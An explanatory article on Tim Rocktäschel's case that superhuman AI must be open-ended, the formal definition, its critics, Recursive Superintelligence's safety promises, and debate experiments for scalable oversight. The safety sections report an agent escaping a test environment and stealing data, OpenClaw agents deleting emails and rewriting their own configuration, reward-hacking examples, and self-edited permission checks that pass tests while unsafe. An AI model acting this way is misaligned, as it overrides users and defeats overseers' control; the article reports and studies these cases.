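# Tim Rocktäschel on open-endedness, superhuman AI and safety

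## Who Rocktäschel is and why he thinks superhuman AI must be open-ended

Tim Rocktäschel is a professor of artificial intelligence at University College London (UCL) and co-founder and chief scientist of Recursive Superintelligence, a company that aims to build self-improving AI. He argues that artificial superhuman intelligence (ASI), AI that performs a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match, will have to be *open-ended*. An open-ended system keeps producing things that are new to the people watching it and that they can still learn from. On this view, a bigger model trained on more text will not be enough, nor will a system that pursues one fixed goal very well. In the abstract of his 2025 talk *Open-Endedness and World Models*, he wrote that ASI requires "a shift from narrow objective optimization" towards open-endedness, a line of AI research he credits to Kenneth Stanley,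 Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune.

Rocktäschel did his doctorate at UCL under Sebastian Riedel, on getting neural networks to reason with logic and language. His website lists his later roles as postdoc in reinforcement learning at Oxford, researcher at Meta AI, professor with a lab at UCL, and leader of Google DeepMind's open-endedness team. Two projects from his time at Meta lead towards his later thesis. "Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" (2019) measured how many facts a language model had learned from its training text alone. The NetHack Learning Environment (2020) turned a notoriously hard computer game, which generates a new dungeon for every play, into a training environment for AI agents.

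Recursive came out of stealth in May 2026. It had raised over $650 million at a $4.65 billion valuation and had fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*. Google's venture arm GV and the investor Greycroft led the round, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD joined it. Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce, is chief executive. In July, Recursive signed a deal with Amazon's cloud business, described in Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. The company plans to automate AI research first and then other sciences. The argument for this plan is older than the company, and most of the argument is in two papers.

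### What "open-ended" means

Researchers in artificial life, who try to reproduce evolution in computers, used the term "open-ended" loosely for decades. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning Problems for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (2023), Olivier Sigaud and colleagues define a process as open-ended if, whenever an observer checks, it will still produce something later that the observer considers new. The problem is that a television showing static could meet this definition, since no two frames are alike.

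Rocktäschel is the last author of the paper that tightened this up. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024), Hughes, Dennis and colleagues start from a system that produces a sequence of artifacts. An artifact can be anything the system makes: a design, a proof, a game strategy. An observer has seen the first *t* of them and tries to predict artifact number *T*, further down the line. The loss ℓ(*t*, *T*) measures how wrong the prediction turns out to be, and E stands for the average over any randomness. The system is open-ended for that observer if two conditions hold. The first is novelty:

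∀*t*, ∀*T* > *t*, ∃*T′* > *T* : E[ℓ(*t*, *T′*)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

In words: stop the observer's learning at any point, pick any future artifact, and a harder one to predict lies beyond it. The second condition is learnability:

∀*T*, ∀*t* < *T*, ∀*t′* with *t* < *t′* < *T* : E[ℓ(*t′*, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)]

Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer's experience grows. The more of the earlier artifacts the observer has seen, the better the prediction.

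Both conditions hold if the expected loss equals *T* − *t*. An observer who has seen 10 artifacts has a loss of 10 on the 20th, 11 on the 21st and 20 on the 30th, so there is always a harder artifact ahead. After the observer studies five more, the loss on the 20th drops to 5.

Two imaginary televisions show how each condition can fail. The first shows pure random noise. The observer learns to estimate the odds for each pixel better, but frame 1,000 is no harder to predict than frame 20, so the loss does not rise with *T* and novelty fails. On the second, someone keeps switching to a channel picked at random. Every switch may surprise the observer, but nothing on the earlier channels helps predict the next one, so learnability fails.

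The observer's choice of loss determines what counts as "interesting", a word that doesn't appear in the formulas. For example, a research student reading another lab's papers pays attention to the method and ignores the font, which is like using a loss that counts only errors about methods. Hughes and colleagues require the observer to fix the loss before knowing anything about the system. Otherwise an observer could discard the artifacts, invent a more satisfying series and call the system open-ended on that basis.

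They also allow a system to be open-ended only up to some time horizon. A person who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles may find the series open-ended for years, until memory fills up. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain rule gets harder again, and the series is no longer learnable.

Other researchers have used the definition. *ROTATE* (2025) presents a method for training agents to work with unfamiliar partners and argues that the method meets both conditions.

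### Go, a simulated playground and a library

In their 2024 paper, Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended. Its artifacts are the successive strategies it reached during training, which included winning moves that professionals found improbable. People who studied these moves got better at the game, but later versions of the program could still beat them. AlphaGo is limited to Go, so playing against itself will never lead it to a new material or a medicine. Hughes and colleagues also concede that people can follow its discoveries largely because people invented the game.

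AdA, a later DeepMind agent, has more to learn because it trains in a simulated 3D world with about 25 billion possible tasks. A scheduler favours the tasks the agent is likely to learn most from, and an observer sees it acquire new skills in an order that makes some sense. After about a month of training, the novelty levels off because the richness of the tasks and the size of the neural network are limited. More computing power alone would not help. POET, which evolves obstacle courses together with the agents that run them, has a similar limit, because the agents can eventually cross any terrain the simulator can represent.

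Foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and adapted to many tasks, such as language models, are not open-ended if their training data are fixed. They can produce a much wider range of outputs than the noisy television, but an observer who has learned the pattern of the training data will likewise stop being surprised.

That verdict holds for an observer "who can model their training dataset", which no human can do. The paper acknowledges that a model trained on most of the internet might well look open-ended to a person for a lifetime, but argues that its limits show when the focus narrows, for example to planning problems. The evidence for this was planning failures in language models from 2023, which newer models have long since replaced. The paper also describes two possible ways past these limits. Developers retrain models on fresh data, and a model can in principle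 recombine ideas within its context, the text it is working on, as long as something outside it checks the results.

### From the definition to superhuman AI

Rocktäschel argues that ASI must be open-ended. Individuals and societies accumulate knowledge by inventing things nobody expected and then building on them, and an ASI must be able to do the same if it is to outdo humans across a wide range of tasks.

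In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argued that the hard part of AI was shifting from learning from data to "learning what data to learn from". A fixed dataset is incomplete and becomes outdated. In reinforcement learning, an agent gathers its own experience by trial and error, but usually inside a simulator that somebody designed in advance, which also limits what it can learn. One of their examples of such a static simulator is NetHack, a game Rocktäschel had helped turn into a research tool.

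Collecting data during use doesn't solve the problem either. Jiang and colleagues imagine an assistant that shops online and finds good deals on Amazon. It visits Amazon more, so it trains mostly on Amazon pages, gets better at using the site and earns more reward there, until it never looks anywhere else. To avoid this, a learner has to seek out experience where it is weak. They propose a score for choosing the next training environment. An environment scores well if the agent can learn from it and if it differs from those already found, but loses points for straying too far from tasks people care about. A system that keeps searching this way would be an "increasingly general intelligence", one that masters more tasks over time without losing the old ones. They claim that such intelligence arises if and only if the exploration is open-ended. The paper reports no experiment to support this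 strong claim, and they say they have no specific method for pursuing the score effectively.

Hughes and colleagues are more careful on this point in the 2024 paper. They accept that a sufficient dataset is possible, since any ASI that is ever built will have consumed some total body of data. They claim only that nobody is likely to assemble such a dataset efficiently in advance. To produce something new and learnable, a system has to adjust to what it has already produced and to what its observers have come to believe, and that takes live experience. Existing records also contain little to imitate, because people seldom write down how an invention came about, including the dead ends. The paper's model is the scientific method, in which people guess, test the guess against evidence, record the result and guess again.

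The remaining problem, which held the field back for years, is that the space of possible programs, theorems or designs is enormous and nearly all of it is junk. Foundation models can help because they have learned roughly what people find interesting from a vast amount of human writing. They can suggest sensible variations on an existing idea and help judge which ones to keep. A foundation model can therefore steer an open-ended search, which can in turn take the model beyond its training data. The paper also predicts that scaling up passive training would soon plateau and would not reach ASI.

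It sketches four overlapping routes:

- Reinforcement learning, with a foundation model inside the system acting as a stand-in for the human observer and pointing the agent towards promising behaviour. Voyager, a Minecraft agent, was an early step: a language model sets its goals, and it stores the skills that work in a library for reuse.
- Self-improvement, where a model criticises and corrects its own output, uses tools such as search engines or code interpreters, and learns from the results.
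- Task generation, which keeps problems at the edge of what an agent can do. The tasks might come from the live web, or from a world model, a model that predicts how an environment changes in response to actions and so can serve as a simulator.
- Evolutionary algorithms, with a language model proposing changes to text or code and helping to select among them. FunSearch found new results in pure mathematics by evolving programs like this.

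### Does superhuman mean endlessly new?

The weak point is the first step, from "superhuman" to "open-ended". The paper defines ASI by a level of performance, which need not keep rising. If developers built a system that outperformed every human at every task on a long list and then froze it, it would be an ASI by that definition, but it might never surprise anyone again. Ruling out such a system requires adding discovery to the list and demanding that it never stop, which assumes the conclusion.

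*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), from Rocktäschel's former employer Google DeepMind, instead describes ASI as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. This description does not include endless novelty. Recursive improvement is one of the paper's four pathways to ASI, alongside scaling, new AI paradigms and large collectives of agents. But large organisations of humans do research, so a system that outperforms them has to make discoveries for at least as long as the two are compared. This claim is weaker than Rocktäschel's claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended, and it seems hard to deny.

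Open-endedness over a finite period may also be the most anyone can have. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) argues that every physical system is finite, so no single architecture can supply novelty without limit; either the novelty runs out or some of it comes from outside. Recursive's home page describes biological and cultural evolution as processes that "have no ceiling". The 2024 paper doesn't require a limitless process, because it considers open-endedness over time horizons. But if open-endedness lasts only for finite periods, the paper's claim that it is "essential" gives no figure for how long an ASI would need it to last.

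AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, reveals a second gap. In their appendix, Hughes and colleagues point out that an oracle who already knew perfect play would find nothing novel in any AlphaZero strategy. The program also eventually becomes so good, and its style so strange, that an average club player can no longer learn from it, and for that player it stops being open-ended. An ASI could likewise stop being open-ended for all of humanity. Hughes and colleagues accept this. They hold that superhuman intelligence will interest people only as far as they can learn to understand it, and that an ASI might go on finding itself open-ended after people no longer do. So an ASI need not be open-ended to human observers, but people have good reason to want one that is, and the paper's discussion of safety depends on this point.

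### Trouble with the formula

Novelty requires that some later artifact always be harder to predict, but it doesn't specify how much harder. Suppose the expected loss on artifact *T* after seeing *t* artifacts is 1 − 2^(−(*T* − *t*)). An observer who has seen 10 artifacts then has a loss of 0.5 on the 11th, 0.75 on the 12th and about 0.999 on the 20th. The loss keeps rising but never reaches 1. After 15 artifacts, the loss on the 20th falls to about 0.969, so learnability holds as well. The system therefore counts as open-ended, even though the loss after 10 artifacts rises by less than a thousandth beyond the 20th. The definition depends only on the order of the losses, which is the same here as in the earlier *T* − *t* example.

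An alternative version in the appendix is stricter, perhaps by accident. There the observer compresses each artifact into a string of bits, and novelty means that the strings get longer. Each increase is at least one whole bit, so their length has to grow without limit, and novelty that fades away no longer qualifies. Hughes and colleagues conjecture that the two versions are equivalent "under appropriate conditions", which would have to exclude cases where novelty fades away.

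Learnability has the opposite problem of being too demanding. Every additional artifact must improve every later prediction, so a single misleading one disqualifies the system. The appendix calls this "rather strict" and offers a softer version, in which the probability that the loss fails to fall must stay below some small number δ. It also notes that an open-ended system can leave large areas unexplored. For example, researchers found strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and that amateurs could learn.

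The most common complaint about the definition is that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) notes that the definition "introduces subjectivity" but adopts it because it is well suited to machine learning. Hughes and colleagues reply that once the observer is fixed, the question is empirical: experimenters can test how well people predict a system's next artifacts, or use a language model as the judge. This is a good answer, and it only requires us to say for whom a system is open-ended.

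Their other, more speculative reply is that all reasonable observers might eventually agree, if their predictions came to resemble Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. But after watching a deterministic program for long enough, such a predictor can foresee the rest of its output almost perfectly, so the remaining surprise shrinks towards zero. Ideal observers might therefore agree that a program running on its own is barely open-ended.

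Fixing the loss in advance also has a drawback. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, objects that most definitions make researchers choose what to measure beforehand, while open-ended systems produce novelty in directions nobody foresaw. Hughes and colleagues need the rule because an observer could cheat without it, but with it an observer may miss a new kind of artifact that the loss doesn't account for.

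Zhu and Van Roy (2026) make the sharpest published criticism in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*. They write that novelty and learnability "do not fully capture open-endedness", because an agent can keep producing new, learnable strategies forever without getting better at anything. Their alternative definition applies to bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses an action and receives a reward that depends on facts hidden from it. For each level of reward, they calculate the minimum information about those facts that an agent needs to reach it. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep earning rewards for which this minimum, averaged over time, grows in proportion to the time spent.

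Most textbook bandit problems fail the test because, with a finite number of actions, there is only so much to learn about which is best. Zhu and Van Roy construct one that passes. It amounts to an endless row of switches, each with its own hidden payoff. The average payoff is negative, so flipping switches at random loses money, but about one in six is worth turning on. An agent can therefore keep increasing its earnings by learning about more switches.

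This deals with useless novelty by bringing back a reward that somebody has to specify, and Rocktäschel wants to move away from such narrow objectives. The approach also covers only bandit problems, as Zhu and Van Roy acknowledge. Actions in those problems don't change the world, whereas a scientific discovery changes which questions come next.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, see their work as a complement to the 2024 definition, which they call behavioural because it describes a system's output and not what inside the system produces it. They suggest the missing part is the invention of new concepts, such as negative numbers or entropy when they were first conceived, and a way to tell which inventions are worth keeping before their value is clear. They know of no current system that does both. They also cite a formal result by Avestimehr and colleagues that is relevant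 to the argument about data. If retraining never widens the range of what a system could produce at the start, the system cannot discover anything outside that range on its own.

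## The risks he sees in open-ended AI, and what critics say

Hughes and colleagues end their 2024 paper by discussing the dangers of the systems they want people to build. They group these dangers into five areas, based on how knowledge passes between people and AI. This part of the paper contains no experiments, and it cites other researchers' work for most remedies.

### Five problem areas

An AI that makes discoveries and acts on them can do harm directly. Some discoveries are dual-use, meaning they can be used for good or harm. A system that searches for medicines could also find poisons. An agent may also learn the wrong goal. If the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the agent may learn to run right rather than to reach the coin, and later run past a coin placed elsewhere. An agent may also follow its instructions literally in a way that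 defeats their purpose. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded for collecting dirt and learns to puncture its own bag so that it can collect the same dirt forever. Hughes and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from reinforcement learning, such as penalising an agent for side effects.

The second area is people's understanding of what the AI makes. If a system designs aircraft, engineers can supervise it as long as they can work out why each design flies, but if the designs keep getting more complex, they may approve planes they cannot assess. AI tools that explain the inner workings of other AI might help, as might systems whose goal is to teach people, but either would have to keep pace with everything the system invents.

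People who understand a system may still be unable to steer it. Designers can change the reward of an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent, but an open-ended system often has no clear objective to change, and it is unpredictable by design. In a field as broad as mathematics or protein design, it could get stuck producing obscure theorems or useless proteins. People could choose which results it builds on, but only among results they have noticed, so the system would also have to alert them to important surprises. The paper acknowledges that directing a system effectively without ending its open-endedness is an open problem.

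Society may also adapt too slowly. In a flash crash, automated traders react to one another and prices collapse within minutes, before anyone can step in. Governments face a similar problem over longer periods when they regulate a new technology. They know little about it at first, and harmful uses may become entrenched while they wait to learn more.

Lastly, the overall system can fail even if every part is safe. The paper gives the example of two systems that each keep innovating alone but both stop when they interact. This stagnation would leave people unable to respond to new challenges. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) describes a more familiar danger, in which agents with harmless individual incentives settle into harmful behaviour as a group.

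### Does a system that people can't follow stop being useful?

Hughes and colleagues call solutions to these problems "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. Their reasoning is based on learnability. Once people can no longer learn from the artifacts a system produces, it is no longer open-ended for them. Developers therefore have a practical reason to work on understanding and steering a system, since this makes it usable as well as safe.

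The step about learnability is true by definition, but a system keeps running even when people can no longer follow it. It may design molecules or write code as well as before, and the 2024 paper acknowledges that it may still be open-ended when the system itself is the observer. The paper therefore gives priority to human observers on safety. That is a good rule for deciding what to build, but companies may not follow it.

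Making a system useful also requires less understanding than making it safe. A company can sell a drug that passes its clinical trials without knowing how the drug works. Usefulness depends more on steering, because a system that finds only useless proteins makes no money. But a developer who can steer a system towards profitable proteins hasn't necessarily learned to steer it away from dangerous ones.

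Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes how people could lose track of a system while formally in charge of it. If AI does all the work of designing its successor and people only approve each step, they may at some point stop understanding the steps but approve them anyway because the AI argues that they are safe. He compares this to a judge deciding on bail after a computer has labelled the defendant "high-risk". If experienced judges defer to a simple system in a familiar setting, people will find it hard to push back against a superhuman one.

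In Conitzer's most extreme scenario, AI thinks about the world in terms that people cannot grasp. Even if it wanted their opinion, asking them would be like asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or Turkey. The dog may have views on whether to eat before going to the park, but these don't help with the choice of country. Such an AI would fail the minimum specifications when it is most capable. Conitzer doesn't claim this will happen. He thinks hardly anyone has worked out which scenario is likely, and he wants an answer before anyone starts the process.

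According to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, Rocktäschel refers to the novelist Stanisław Lem's idea of an "information barrier", the point at which knowledge grows too fast for people to keep up with it or make sense of it. Recursive wants to break through this barrier by fully automating the scientific method. Discovery could then continue past the barrier, but people would be no better at absorbing the results unless the system also taught them, which is essential by the standard of the 2024 paper.

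### Growing stronger through failure

If some failures are inevitable and unpredictable, no one can design them out. Hughes and colleagues therefore propose that safety should be "anti-fragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that gain from shocks. The combined system of people and AI would notice new dangers, respond quickly and be stronger afterwards. The proposal draws on the physicist David Deutsch's view that problems are unavoidable but solvable once they arise.

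This works only if the system survives each failure. If the first stage of a project carries a 1% risk of an irreversible disaster, and the lessons of each stage halve the risk of the next, the total risk is about 2%, however long the project runs. Without learning, the risk would stay at 1% per stage, and the total would reach about 63% after a hundred stages. Learning therefore removes most of the risk, but half of the remaining 2% comes from the first stage, before anyone has learned anything, and only precautions taken beforehand can reduce that part.

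Ecoffet and colleagues had already described the opposite approach, which they call selective discovery. It means finding good solutions without ever trying a catastrophic one. As a simple test, they suggest having an algorithm find as many new behaviours as possible for a simulated robot without ever crashing it into a wall. They leave open how often this is possible and how large the drawbacks would be.

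Learning from failure also requires noticing it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an agent had escaped from a protected test environment, broken into another AI company's system and stolen data. Schlak (2026) reports in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go "Foom"?* that nobody discovered this for several days. OpenAI could fix the test environment afterwards, but it could not make the stolen data secret again.

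Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment with simulated harm in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*. They had language models repeatedly edit small programs that check whether a user has permission to do something. Some edited programs saved time by reusing an earlier decision, and they passed every test. The experimenters then changed the rules so that permission could be withdrawn elsewhere without changing the local record these programs used, and the programs continued to act without permission.

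The experimenters followed 48 runs in which the system chose among its stored programs. When it used the old test scores, it kept an unsafe program in 22 runs, although the archive held a correct one every time. When the experimenters updated the scores under the new rules, all 48 runs ended with a program that passed the original tests, though three were still unsafe on a second, independent set. Another comparison covered 14 cases, across the two models tested, in which the current program was unsafe and every proposed replacement also failed. Going back to the original program restored safety in all 14, whereas keeping the current program never did.

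So failures alone didn't make these systems safer. The outcome depended on rules people had written for retesting and rollback. The experiment was also forgiving, since the original program still worked after the rules changed and was easy to restore. The language model doing the editing never changed. The survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that when a system revises its own method of improvement, earlier safety checks may no longer be valid.

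### Creativity against control

The 2020 paper by Ecoffet and colleagues is the earliest full statement of the safety problem, and Hughes and colleagues cite it at the start of their discussion. Jeff Clune, who co-wrote it, is now Rocktäschel's co-founder. The paper distinguishes three things that can differ: what the designers want, what the search rewards, and what the resulting agents want. Biological evolution, for example, rewards survival and reproduction. It produced humans with desires for food and sex that used to serve those ends, but humans have since invented birth control, and some now die of obesity.

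Designers of ordinary AI systems try to write down what they want and reward it, whereas designers of open-ended systems reward something indirect, such as novelty, and hope that useful things emerge. The paper compares designers of open-ended systems to the regulators of an economy. It adds that a gap between the reward and the agents' desires isn't always bad, because much of what people value, including art and justice, comes from ignoring evolution's "goal". Full control might remove this benefit along with the danger.

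People can sometimes reshape what an open-ended process in nature has produced. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and experimenters bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But when Australians released cane toads to control a pest, the toads devastated wildlife and left the pest unaffected. Ecoffet and colleagues propose running a search for a while, copying it and letting the copies continue separately, to see how far they diverge. If the copies ended up in similar places, designers would have some hope of predicting the outcome. The 2024 paper proposes addressing this concern with human feedback and AI stand-ins for human judgement, but it offers no way to guarantee the result.

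In a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2026, Sheth and colleagues argue from the 2024 definition that nobody can foresee everything an open-ended system will make, including its dangerous inventions. The definition requires novelty, which means that a harder-to-predict artifact always lies ahead. Their conclusion follows, but an unpredictable system isn't necessarily harmful. We can't predict a superhuman Go program's next move, for example, but we know it will be on the board. Whether an open-ended system has any such boundary depends on where it runs and what it can do there.

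They also argue that a system can pass a safety check and later produce something unsafe. Let *R*ₜ(*A*) be the harm an observer expects from artifact *A*, given what they know at time *t*, and let ε be the largest acceptable amount. The check fails over time if one artifact has *R*ₜ ≤ ε and a later one has *R*ₜ > ε. Both estimates use the observer's knowledge at time *t*, so the formula covers dangers the observer can already foresee. It leaves out the worse case, an artifact the observer wrongly believes to be safe.

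Their practical examples come from OpenClaw, an AI agent that acts on its user's behalf. One user had told it to ask before acting, but the software dropped this instruction when the agent's working memory filled up. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another OpenClaw agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. The second case fits the argument better because the agent was altering the rules meant to guide it, whereas the first was a memory failure that could affect any agent working on a long task.

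Sheth and colleagues conclude that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving two always worsens the third. They point to OpenClaw's library, which grew to more than 5,400 add-ons within 60 days of launch, and to an audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in it. Safety work fell behind growth in this case, but that doesn't show the trade-off is unavoidable. Hughes and colleagues expect safety and usefulness to improve together, at least where understanding is concerned, but they have no measurements to support this either.

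The two papers disagree more about timing than about remedies. Hughes and colleagues want researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness "in tandem", because the solutions may depend on how the system works. Sheth and colleagues want the risks dealt with before large-scale deployment, though they say they don't want to restrict development broadly. One of their proposals would suit both sides. It would limit how much more complex each artifact may be than the last, giving people time to keep learning.

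### What Rocktäschel and Recursive have promised

Rocktäschel published a popular-science book, *Artificial Intelligence: 10 Things You Should Know*, in 2024. That October, on the TWIML AI podcast episode *Is Artificial Superintelligence Imminent?*, he discussed whether superintelligence is attainable. He also discussed his research on debate between language models, which may help people supervise AI that knows more than they do.

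Rocktäschel's best-known forecast dates from 2026. On 11 June, *Recursive Superintelligence Aims to Revolutionize AI Development* (Miller, 2026) reported that the company planned to develop recursively self-improving AI within two years. The figure comes from a short broadcast interview in which Rocktäschel described automating the whole research cycle, from idea to tested result. When the interviewer asked about time frames, he answered, "Two years." Pressed on whether he really meant self-improving AI, he replied that versions of it have always existed, since a reinforcement-learning agent already learns from its own experience. He said the new kind would propose ideas and explanations in language and build on its earlier discoveries. He didn't say how capable this AI would be or how much work people would still do, so it will be hard to tell whether the forecast has come true.

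Clune is more cautious. He told Schlak in July that he saw about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five. The two founders may mean different things by "self-improving AI". If they don't, Rocktäschel's answer is better read as a target than a prediction.

Asked about guardrails, Rocktäschel said that safety has to be "baked into the system" and gave two reasons for optimism. First, an AI that must state its ideas and show its evidence leaves an audit trail that people can check. Second, developers can use new capabilities for defence, for example by having AI attack a model and then training the model to resist. Sheth and colleagues accept that open-ended methods can make models more robust, but argue that the same methods can produce failures nobody has tested for. An audit trail also stops protecting people once they can no longer follow it.

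Recursive promises on its home page that "we will prioritize safety". In Amazon's July announcement, Recursive described its AI as running experiments on how to "safely improve itself". Clune writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that Recursive will scale up its safety work as the technology becomes more powerful. None of these statements specifies a danger level at which the company would stop, a test that a system must pass or an outside body that would check.

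Other developers have gone further in their published commitments. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The policies METR first studied all used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that call for stronger safeguards. The list predates Recursive's launch, and the company does not appear to have published such a policy since.

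Clune's essay is the fullest defence of the company's decision to go ahead. He writes that he has lost sleep over the risks, and gives three reasons for working on self-improving AI anyway: it could cure diseases and end poverty, somebody will build it regardless, and open-ended methods can help find and repair weaknesses in AI. The second reason supports working on safety, but it is a weaker argument for starting another company, because a well-funded competitor may speed up development and leave everyone less time to prepare. Clune also gives no estimate of the chance of disaster, so readers can't check his judgement that the benefits outweigh the risks.

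### Objections to full autonomy

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, objects to the project itself. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), he called fully autonomous self-improvement "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity". His main reason is that AI works much faster than people, so the process speeds up as AI does more of the research. An audit trail is little use if the system makes changes much faster than people can review them.

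John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, gives a calmer account in the same article. He says that developers have for years used each generation of models to help build the next, and that attempts to have AI train new AI have brought minor improvements but no great creative leaps. Aguirre thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps.

Conitzer objects to the hope that AI will solve the safety problem for us. He welcomes AI's help with alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend. But if people hand over all of that research, their last alignment work will be building the AI that takes it over, and they will have to get it right without understanding what comes next. Rocktäschel and Clune propose using AI to find and fix weaknesses, which doesn't require handing over everything. A company that aims to automate all AI research will still have to decide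 how much alignment research to hand over.

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in 2026, wants the leading labs to pause progress on algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He argues in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) that China could otherwise steal a superintelligence midway through its development, and the labs could then no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. Recursive wants its AI to make the kind of progress he would pause, by discovering better algorithms. Christiano also thinks no current method, on its own, has a better than even chance of keeping a superintelligence under control. Much like Rocktäschel, he hopes AI will find the solution as it improves.

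## Experiments on debate and on automated testing of language models

*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let weaker judges supervise AI that knows more than they do. In 2018, Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei published one of the main proposals, in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a person or a weaker AI decides which is right. The proposal assumes that telling the truth in such a contest is easier than lying.

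*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), a large test of this idea, found that debate helped judges who lacked the information needed to answer a question. An earlier study of the same kind had found no benefit when language models did the debating. Akbir Khan, then at UCL, led the project. Rocktäschel is one of the paper's ten authors and is listed among those who advised on the research and edited the text. The paper won a best-paper award at the machine-learning conference ICML.

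### Two debaters and a judge who hasn't read the story

The questions come from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension test based on long texts. Khan and colleagues used science-fiction stories with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They kept only hard questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and rated as unambiguous. They offered two answers to each question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one.

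Two copies of the same language model (GPT-4-Turbo in the main experiment) read the whole story, and each is given one answer to defend. They argue for three rounds, writing at most 150 words per turn. Both write at the same time, so each can reply only to earlier rounds. They can quote the story, and software marks a quotation as verified only if it matches the text exactly. The judge reads the question, the answers and the debate, but not the story, and is told to trust only verified quotations.

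In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single adviser who has read the story argues for one answer while the judge asks questions. The adviser defends the wrong answer half the time, and the judge doesn't know when. The adviser can write twice as much per turn as a debater, so the judge reads about the same amount in both conditions.

One question is who Teena is and what role she plays in the first two chapters of a story. Both answers describe her as Eddie's friend and neighbour. According to answer A, they hike to look for uranium, find no radioactivity and have lunch. According to answer B, Eddie spends the hike teaching her all about isotopes.

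Debater A opens by quoting Eddie's remark, after a morning of searching, that there doesn't seem to be anything out there. Debater B quotes a long passage in which Eddie explains how scientists make elements radioactive. The passage is in the story, so B looks at least as convincing at first. In the second round, A points out that Eddie gives this explanation over dinner, after the hike, and quotes Teena's mother asking him what a radioisotope is. B responds with more of Eddie's physics, but nothing to show that the lesson happened on the hike. In the last round, B argues that the timing matters less than Teena's continuing education. The human judge chooses A with 85% confidence, because the talk about isotopes seems to have taken place at dinner.

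A single adviser defending B could have quoted the same passage and left out the dinner. Khan and colleagues examined all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges in the final test. This kind of omission was the main problem with single advisers, and in 74% of the wrong verdicts under them, the judge had failed to extract the key evidence from an adviser defending the wrong answer. The most common cause in debates was poor use of evidence by the debater with the correct answer, usually a bad choice of quotations, which occurred in 67% of the wrong verdicts.

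The table shows how often judges chose the correct answer. Guessing would give 50%.

| Help available to the judge | Model judge | Human judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 60% |
| Single adviser | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The final human test involved 21 judges and 47 questions. Debate brought people close to the 89% that readers with access to the text had scored on the hard questions in the original dataset, though Khan and colleagues expected such readers to do better on the questions selected for this study. A model judge that could read the story scored about 92%, so debate left a larger gap for model judges. People were also more accurate when they were confident. When Khan and colleagues discarded debate verdicts with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and judges were right on 94% of them.

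The model judge scored 54% partly because it accepted the adviser's answer too readily. A judge that always did so would score 50%, since half of the advisers defend the wrong answer. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the researcher Julian Michael says, apparently about this experiment, that the AI judge accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time. Debate's lead over the adviser would therefore probably have been smaller with a more sceptical model.

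*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the single-adviser condition resembles everyday use of AI, where a person decides whether to accept one model's answer. But the adviser was assigned the wrong answer half the time, which doesn't happen with ordinary chatbots, so these scores don't measure how often chatbots mislead their users.

### What happened when the debaters became more persuasive

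A developer can measure how persuasive a debater is by counting how often judges side with it, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. If more persuasive debaters also led judges to the truth more often, developers could improve oversight on questions that nobody can answer yet.

Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly by having them write several drafts of each argument, usually up to 16. A second model, which hadn't read the story either, chose the draft it found most convincing. In some versions, a model also criticised a draft and the debater revised it. Twenty debaters then competed in a tournament, and the experimenters rated them on the Elo scale used in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first should win with probability

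1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400))

For example, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 drafts had a rating of 141, and the older GPT-3.5 using the same method had −60. GPT-4-Turbo should therefore win about 76% of debates between the two.

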